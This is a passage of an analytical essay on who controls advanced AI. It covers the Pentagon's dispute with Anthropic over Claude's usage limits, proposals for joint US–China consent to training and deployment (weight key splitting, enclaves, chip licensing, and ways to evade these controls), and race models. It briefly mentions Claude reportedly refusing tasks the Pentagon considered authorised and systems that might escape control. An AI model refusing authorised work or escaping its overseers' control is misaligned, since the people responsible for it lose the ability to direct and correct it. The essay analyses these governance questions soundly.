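Anthropic gave its consent through a contract worth up to $200 million. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which the company says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

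This was standing consent with two exclusions, and Anthropic did not ask to approve individual operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader limits in November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He may have been describing the company's ordinary terms rather than its final offer. If the limits were that broad, a large part of the defence industry could not have used Claude for its main work.

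Talks broke down in February 2026. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. On 4 March, Hegseth sent formal notices under two laws.

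### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that the measures were "illegal and baseless". She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had just tried to compel Anthropic to supply them and were still discussing its Mythos model.

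On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before it did not require Anthropic to have bad motives.

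Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The company could therefore influence in advance which kinds of task Claude would perform, but unlike the American officer with a Thor key, it could not stop a particular operation.

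The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On the majority's reading, any supplier that openly builds a limit into its product could be labelled a supply chain risk, just like one that hides a flaw in it.

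For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on military work, though the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

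### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that a private vendor should not dictate military operations. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander who has planned around a model needs to know that it will work. Trump's June memorandum similarly calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict".

Anthropic argues, in part, that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Wang's point that developers know their own models best applies here too, so a general who overrules the company's advice may not understand the risk.

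This reasoning supports the restriction on weapons much better than the one on surveillance. A model that searched millions of Americans' records accurately would be more troubling than one that did it badly. Anthropic objects to such surveillance on civil liberties grounds, where it has no special expertise, but it doesn't need expertise to decline the work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and a supplier is likewise free not to sell. It is harder to say what the government may take from a company that refuses, besides its contract.

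The Pentagon's appeal to democracy would be stronger if Congress had decided which autonomous weapons were acceptable. The senior review requirement comes from a departmental directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, so "all lawful purposes" leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon itself. Congress may take a larger role in that decision. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill stresses human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it would not necessarily adopt Anthropic's limits.

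### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have interrupted any operation. The military used Claude to support the war in Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC's reporting in Freedom Bunker. There is also no evidence that the Pentagon had an autonomous weapon ready to use with Claude. In July, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon was insisting on preserving its future options.

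By 8 June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The tests show that three rivals were available within four months, but not that all three had accepted the uses Anthropic refused. If they had, Anthropic's refusal changed only who supplied the military, but the Pentagon would face the same dispute again with any rival that kept similar limits.

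Refusing was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. A company that sold mainly to the Pentagon might not have survived the same exclusion.

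The June memorandum makes it harder for every supplier to refuse later. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier can still decline to sign, but once it has delivered the model, it has about as little power to withdraw it as a developer that has released open weights. The supplier also needs the government's consent for major updates.

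Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, and bring in models from several vendors. But they may keep an offending supplier for up to a year if national security requires it. This exception may still give Anthropic some bargaining power. In May, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and repair software flaws.

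## Proposals for joint American and Chinese control of advanced AI

The Pentagon could look for another supplier when Anthropic refused its terms. The United States and China can't replace each other, because they are the two leading developers of AI and neither answers to a higher authority. Researchers have designed institutions that would require both countries to agree before anyone built a more powerful system, and locks that would stop either country from acting alone. Neither government has adopted these designs. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and their leaders had talked of going further.

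### A council of two

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI far smarter than people, built with today's methods, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions.

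The draft requires joint consent to train a model rather than to release it. It sets limits by the number of computing operations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

| Computing operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

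The prohibition on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ operations. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the FRONTIER Act before Congress would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶.

The middle band is a clear case of two-party authorisation. The developer's government would report the run in advance, with all the training code and data. One inspector from each country would check on site that the run used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The commentary on this article describes a duty of "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article and may be left over from another version.

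*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, published to accompany a book by two of the institute's leaders. It would instead treat thirty days without a reply from the international agency as approval, although the agency could extend the period by giving notice. Its council would have fifteen members and decide most questions by majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together.

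Two governments that must agree may be slow to respond to a new danger, so Scher and colleagues give the head of the technical body, the Director-General, an emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size below which chip clusters go unmonitored, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. In effect, both governments would consent in advance to temporary changes. The wording leaves unclear whether either government could use its general veto to end a change before the thirty days were up.

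The treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, accept that controls on training would not be enough if simply running a trained model could cause a catastrophe. By the summer of 2026, a treaty that controlled only new training would not have covered Mythos 5, which already worried one of the treaty's two main signatories.

### A joint laboratory and a multinational project

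Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, consider a ban hopeless because both countries would have to give up models that have military uses but will be even more important for medicine, science and industry. They note instead that software costs almost nothing to copy, so if the leading country gave each new model to the other, neither would gain a military advantage. But a promise to share isn't credible, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

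One proposal would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it so that it had the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running them roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

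Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, each country could apparently deploy its own version without the other's consent, since they do not propose a joint vote on releases. The joint laboratory would still make it easier to refuse a release, because a government that wanted to delay a risky model would have less reason to fear that its rival would get ahead, provided that the laboratory really was the best in the world.

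*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes a project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member, but the author presumed that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries formed in the 1960s to share communications satellites. Forethought published it as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong.

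The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a deployment but could not approve one without at least five other founders.

To back up this rule, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeded.

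The eight founders other than the United States would together hold only 15% of the equity, so they could never win a major vote against it. But any six of them could decrypt the weights without the United States. For the American veto to cover decryption as well, decryption would have to require the American part of the key every time.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes starting with a project run by the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. The project would need the consent of several governments, but for most of its duration it would not need China's.

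### Splitting a secret in two

Simple arithmetic is enough to make a lock that needs two keys. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and a second number, chosen at random, is 3. They define the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The United States receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. China receives the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11.

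Together they can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. The line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, so the secret is 7.

With only its own share, the United States knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, or 5 if the secret were 5. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so the share rules out none of them, and extra computing power would not help.

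In practice, the secret would be a very large number that serves as the key to the encrypted weights. The method also works for larger groups. Two points determine a straight line and six determine a fifth-degree curve, so a lock can require any six of nine shares. If a lock needs k of n shares, any k holders can open it and any n − k + 1 can keep it shut. One refusal blocks a two-of-two lock. Blocking Forethought's six-of-nine lock would take four refusals, but opening it improperly would take six holders.

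Splitting the key protects it only while the pieces are apart. Somebody has to create the key before it can be split, and the laboratory that trains the model has the weights before anyone encrypts them. When the countries later combine their shares, whoever controls the computer can copy the key, decrypt the weights and keep them. The second country would then have permanently lost its veto by consenting once, much as it would if the developer had published the weights.

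### Running a model that nobody can copy

Secure hardware could close part of this gap. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted, so the computer's owner can't read them. It can also produce a signed report of the program it is running. Each country would check this report and send its share only to an enclave running a program both had approved. The enclave would combine the shares, decrypt the weights and run the model without showing the weights to anyone.

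A small version of this has worked. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied questions about biology. OpenMined, a non-profit software group, placed both in an enclave. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model but not the questions, and the institute could not get the model's weights. Once set up, the evaluation took less than two hours.

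That test involved a company and a friendly government, neither of which was likely to attack the hardware, and engineers had not yet scaled the method up to the largest models. The test also protected each side's secrets during an evaluation, which is easier than giving two rival states a veto over a model in daily use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described shared control through such hardware as hypothetical and called for researchers to demonstrate it.

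The same survey covers ways to run a model without assembling it. In model splitting, each party holds a different part of the weights, and the parts must work together to produce an answer. The survey found little earlier work on splitting models for shared control. Other methods let computers work on encrypted numbers, and every party's key is needed to read the result. These methods are much slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious drawback for models that already need vast data centres.

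A further weakness of splitting is that a participant could steal or buy the other parts over the years and assemble the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) offers a defence in which the parts keep changing. As a toy example, suppose one part multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 10. The parts then change to multiply by 4 and 2.5, which still gives 10. A thief who combines the old first part with the new second part gets a model that multiplies by 5, so the stolen model doesn't work.

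The researchers designed this scheme for many small participants who want to train a model together and share the income. They assume that most participants are honest, and that any attackers have far less computing power than it took to train the model. Neither assumption holds for the United States and China, because if one of two parties cheats there is no honest majority, and either country could train a comparable model by itself.

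Another design would build the requirement for joint consent into the chips. Each chip would store the public keys of both governments and stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new licence signed by both. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described a version with a single authority, which they called offline licensing. Adding a second signature is easy, but it is hard to make a chip that resists tampering by a state with its own laboratories and unlimited time. Scher and colleagues say the coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls on chips. Their plan would initially rely on inspectors with continuous physical access.

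By contrast, some AI companies already require joint approval for access to model weights. In a 2024 description of its research systems, OpenAI wrote that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person, and that such permissions expired. Anthropic listed "two-party authorization" for access to weights among more than 100 security controls announced in May 2025. Despite its name, this is a two-person rule. It protects the weights from a spy or a dishonest employee but can't stop the company's leaders from releasing a model, since they can tell both employees to approve.

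### Ways around joint control

A lock on one model would not stop a country from secretly training another, and either country would have a strong motive to do so if it thought the other was about to get ahead. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding chips. They propose that the signatories search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers.

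Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A country that wanted to exceed the upper limit of 10²⁴ quickly would therefore need a much larger hidden cluster, which would be easier to find.

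The proposers have two other replies to doubts about verification. First, the United States and China would each keep their own intelligence operations, so neither would have to trust the international body's findings. Second, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Belfield adds that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This makes new chips easier to track, but it doesn't help locate existing ones.

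Goldstein and Salib have a weaker answer to the secret project. They expect the joint laboratory to have so much talent and computing power that no national project could beat it. But a secret project could start with the joint laboratory's latest model, which its government would already have, and improve it using what its researchers had learned there. Goldstein and Salib count this flow of ideas between the two countries as an advantage. The two governments would need much the same inspections as under the ban to be sure that neither was secretly building something better.

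Sharing a project among several countries also creates more opportunities for theft. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a commenter argued that stopping the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. The paper's reply was that founders would hold only encrypted pieces of the weights, and that countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to build their own. Encryption protects the stored pieces, but a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host country controls the data centre's building, power supply and staff.

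The host country could also seize the hardware openly. Forethought's kill switches would help only if another founder used them before the host disconnected them. Captors with enough time might also break a lock on the weights, as they might the locks on NATO's nuclear weapons, and a host government would have plenty of time. Under the institute's treaty, either superpower could expel the inspectors and start training on its declared chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. They rely on sanctions and, if these fail, on other means of disrupting the project. They mention in their commentary that chips gathered in a few places are easier to "surveil and strike", so the final safeguard is partly the threat of an attack.

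Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan in which the signatories would destroy their chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to respond. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. This makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to respond if a country breaks it.

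Retraining from scratch gets easier every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, few enough to need no approval. This is their main reason for proposing to ban research into better methods as well as large training runs. They admit the ban might fail if someone found an approach that needed far fewer chips.

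Better methods would also change the effect of a deadlock. When the two council members disagree, the existing rules stay in force, so a deadlock would at first preserve the ban. But as methods improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models each year, and a government that benefited from this could keep the limit in place by refusing to lower it. The Director-General could lower it for thirty days, but the appointment needs consensus, so either government could block it and leave the post empty.

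Surprise inspections of suspected violations also require the council's approval. Taken alone, the consensus rule would let a superpower veto an inspection of its own sites, although the treaty refers to separate procedures that might prevent this. The related draft with fifteen members requires only a majority vote.

Requiring consent from both the United States and China protects each from the other but does not protect other countries. If Washington and Beijing both decided that a larger model was worth the risk, they could raise the limits or allow an exception, while the treaty kept advanced chips away from countries that had not signed. Other signatories could attend the council's discussions by invitation but could not vote. The Quebec Agreement similarly gave Japan no protection in 1945, because the two governments that had to consent to using the atomic bomb, the United States and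 Britain, were allies in the war against Japan.

More keyholders would make collusion harder. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to demand checks on power because each member would fear domination by the others, but it concedes that the coalition's nine founding members would not be representative of the world, which would be unjust to most people. A council with vetoes for India, Brazil and Nigeria would be fairer, but each new veto would make it harder to tighten a limit or approve a useful exception.

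### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments do not appear to have signed any agreement on AI. They have published separate statements that match on two points, and their leaders and officials have made broader claims in speeches and interviews.

| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Statements by both governments, September 2026 |
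| A channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments, September 2026 |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of Xi's remarks, November 2026 |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, November 2026 |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary, November 2026 |

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached an earlier, narrower understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

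Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry then confirmed plans for a formal dialogue. Xi's visit to Washington in September led to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

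Trump did not seem to want more at that stage. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help each government notice dangers it would otherwise miss, although adopting identical tests would make their judgements less independent.

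Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, but reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Its account does not mention guardrails or military AI.

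The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, written shortly after the meeting, noted that the White House had not yet released its own account.

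If Bessent's version became a formal commitment, it might go beyond current American policy, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Its effect would depend largely on what "involved" means. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is involved in an attack that a drone carries out by itself in the afternoon. Each country would use its own personnel, so neither would gain a say in the other's decisions.

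The September measures provide for consultation at most. An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but neither has promised to seek the other's approval before training or releasing a model. Competition also continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA.

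Scher and colleagues proposed building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because they did not expect the two governments to accept it all at once. The dialogue and the incident channel could serve as a first stage. Trump and Xi have another chance to define the guardrails in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

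## How competition changes the decision to refuse

The United States and China each expect the other to keep building more capable AI, which makes it hard for either to promise to stop. A company or regulator that can veto a single release has a smaller version of the same problem. If a rival will soon offer a similar system, refusing may mean giving up a lot while preventing very little.

### When refusing is worth the cost

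Suppose a developer is deciding whether to agree to the release of a dangerous system, and a rival will release a similar one with probability q whatever the developer does. If the developer refuses, it loses the profit from the launch, V. If the rival then releases its system, the developer also loses its rank in the market, worth R. The expected cost of refusal is therefore V + qR.

Let p be the chance that the system causes a disaster and D the harm if it does. The developer counts only a share s of that harm, because strangers would suffer most of it. Refusing prevents the disaster only if the rival also holds back, so the expected benefit is (1−q)·p·s·D. The developer refuses when

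(1−q)·p·s·D > V + qR, or equivalently q < (p·s·D − V) / (p·s·D + R).

With V = 1, R = 3 and p·s·D = 5, the threshold is 4/8, so the developer refuses only if q is below 0.5. At q = 0.2, a developer that refuses averts a loss of 4 and gives up 1.6. At q = 0.8, the system is just as dangerous, but the developer would avert a loss of only 1 and give up 3.4.

If two such developers face each other, their expectations can decide the outcome. Both refuse when each is confident that the other will refuse, which puts q near 0. If each expects the other to release, q is near 1 and both release, although both would have done better by refusing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It arises only if the developers care enough about the harm. If p·s·D is less than V, a developer releases the system even without a rival.

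The model rests on four simplifying assumptions: the rival ignores the refusal, a refusal is permanent, nobody pays compensation for harm, and a second release adds no danger to the first. The last assumption matters most. Suppose instead that each system has a separate 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that the developer values its share of the harm at 100. If both companies release, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%, compared with 5% if only the rival does. Refusing then averts an expected loss of 4.75 even when the rival is certain to release, which is more than the 4 the developer gives up by refusing.

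The assumption that another release adds no danger fits misuse better than accidents. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, but each developer's system could escape control separately. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse for releasing a system that might escape control than for releasing one that criminals might misuse.

### Approvers with and without a stake in the race

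For an approver with no stake in the race, V and R are both zero, so it refuses a dangerous system at any q below 1. But a good approver would also count the system's benefit to the public, B, which the public may lose if it refuses. If the rival releases a similar system, the public gets the benefit and runs the risk whatever the approver decides. Refusing therefore prevents the harm and loses the benefit with the same probability, 1−q. The approver compares (1−q)·p·D with (1−q)·B. The factor 1−q cancels, so the approver should refuse whenever p·D is greater than B, and a rival's progress is no reason to lower that standard.

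A government racing another state has its own stake in the decision. It may count more of the harm than a company does, because its citizens would suffer it, but it may also lose more by falling behind. With p·s·D = 10, V = 1 and R = 12, it stops refusing once q reaches about 0.41, a lower value than for the company in the first example. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, reasoning this way on 8 September, and in the model's terms treating q as 1: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

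Governments have one advantage over companies because a national veto can cover every developer in the country. When it does, q refers only to foreign rivals.

Competition can also make two approvers' decisions more alike without changing what either knows. Microsoft and OpenAI both stood to lose from a delayed launch, so both would probably have agreed to launch at a similar value of q. A second approver with the same stake as the first adds the least protection when the race is closest. Approvers can also have non-commercial stakes. Britain, for example, feared losing atomic cooperation with the United States, and later gave up its veto.

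### Developers outside the rule

A two-party rule protects the public less if it covers only some developers. Suppose five developers each build a system with the same danger, and each wrongly clears its system with probability 0.2, the single-reviewer error rate used earlier. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases its system is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| Developers that need a second approval | Chance that at least one releases the system |
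|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Three of the five | 43% |
| Four of the five | 32% |
| All five, each with its own second approver | 18% |
| All five, with one verdict from a shared second approver | 13% |

When the rule covers three developers, the two outside it would by themselves produce a 36% chance of release. Signing up the last few developers therefore matters more than improving the reviews of those already covered. The 18% figure also assumes that each second approver's mistakes are independent of its developer's. If they are correlated at 0.5, the figure rises to 47%.

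A shared approver does better than five separate ones because the second review has only one chance to go wrong, but a single false alarm would block all five developers.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. When several people can each take an action alone, and each judges its value with some error, the person who overestimates its value most is the most likely to act. The group therefore acts too often, even if everyone in it is careful and wants the best for the world. The most optimistic member's error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

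Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, perhaps by sharing their evidence first or going ahead only if a majority would. They also point out that the problem reverses when anyone can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A rule that gave every government a veto over every release would have this problem.

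The error rates from the earlier worked example show how much a developer should learn from a rival's refusal. If 5% of systems are dangerous, a developer that has cleared its own system can put the chance that it is dangerous at about 1%. If the developer learns that one rival has reviewed a similar system and refused to release it, the figure rises to about 9%. After two refusals it is 43%, and after four it is 98%. These figures hold only if the rivals judged independently and refused on safety grounds. Developers would also have to publish their refusals, which they have little commercial reason to do.

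### How a lead affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses teams that knowingly take risks to finish first, unlike those in the unilateralist's curse, who release dangerous systems by mistake.

In the model, each team chooses a safety level x between 0 and 1, the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

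Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety x, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below x − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about x − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1−e)·x. The follower holds back as long as (1−e)·x is at least x − Δ, which is true when x is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

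With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts this to 40%. A joint laboratory such as Goldstein and Salib's "OpenSeek" would reduce enmity, because each country would share in the other's success. Export controls on chips are meant to increase the lead, although they may also increase enmity.

Armstrong and his co-authors find that extra teams can add to the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that can see it is only slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win. Publishing refusals can still be worthwhile because it tells rivals about a shared danger, but a report that also reveals how advanced the refused system was could make the race more dangerous.

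Later writers have questioned whether AI development is this kind of race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that customers, courts and regulators already give companies reasons to build safe products. They argue that cooperation becomes easier when companies trust one another, share the gains and lose little if a partner defects. Katja Grace, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), objects that people often assume an arms race without checking the payoffs. If an unsafe system would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains by building it first.

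Grace's objection is strong against anyone who accepts a high chance of extinction and still wants to race. It is weaker if developers disagree about the danger, because a team that believes the risk is small will still think the race is worth winning.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

The three largest American developers all address competition from rivals in their safety policies, but in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

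In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

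Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving only what it calls "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) recommends some measures to the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant developers took them. DeepMind says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones.

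| Situation | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Ordinary safeguards apply | Will delay as needed while it has a significant lead | No separate rule |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Ordinary safeguards apply | Will match or exceed them, and delay until it can | More reason to adopt its full protocols |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May relax its own, on conditions | No promise to delay | May not adopt its full protocols |

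OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI has to establish that a rival has been careless before it can relax its safeguards, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, which must be common, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply.

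However, OpenAI's clause could let standards fall a long way, because staying slightly above the least careful developer requires little if that developer has almost no safeguards. The outcome would depend mainly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI's own leadership would judge whether the company had met it.

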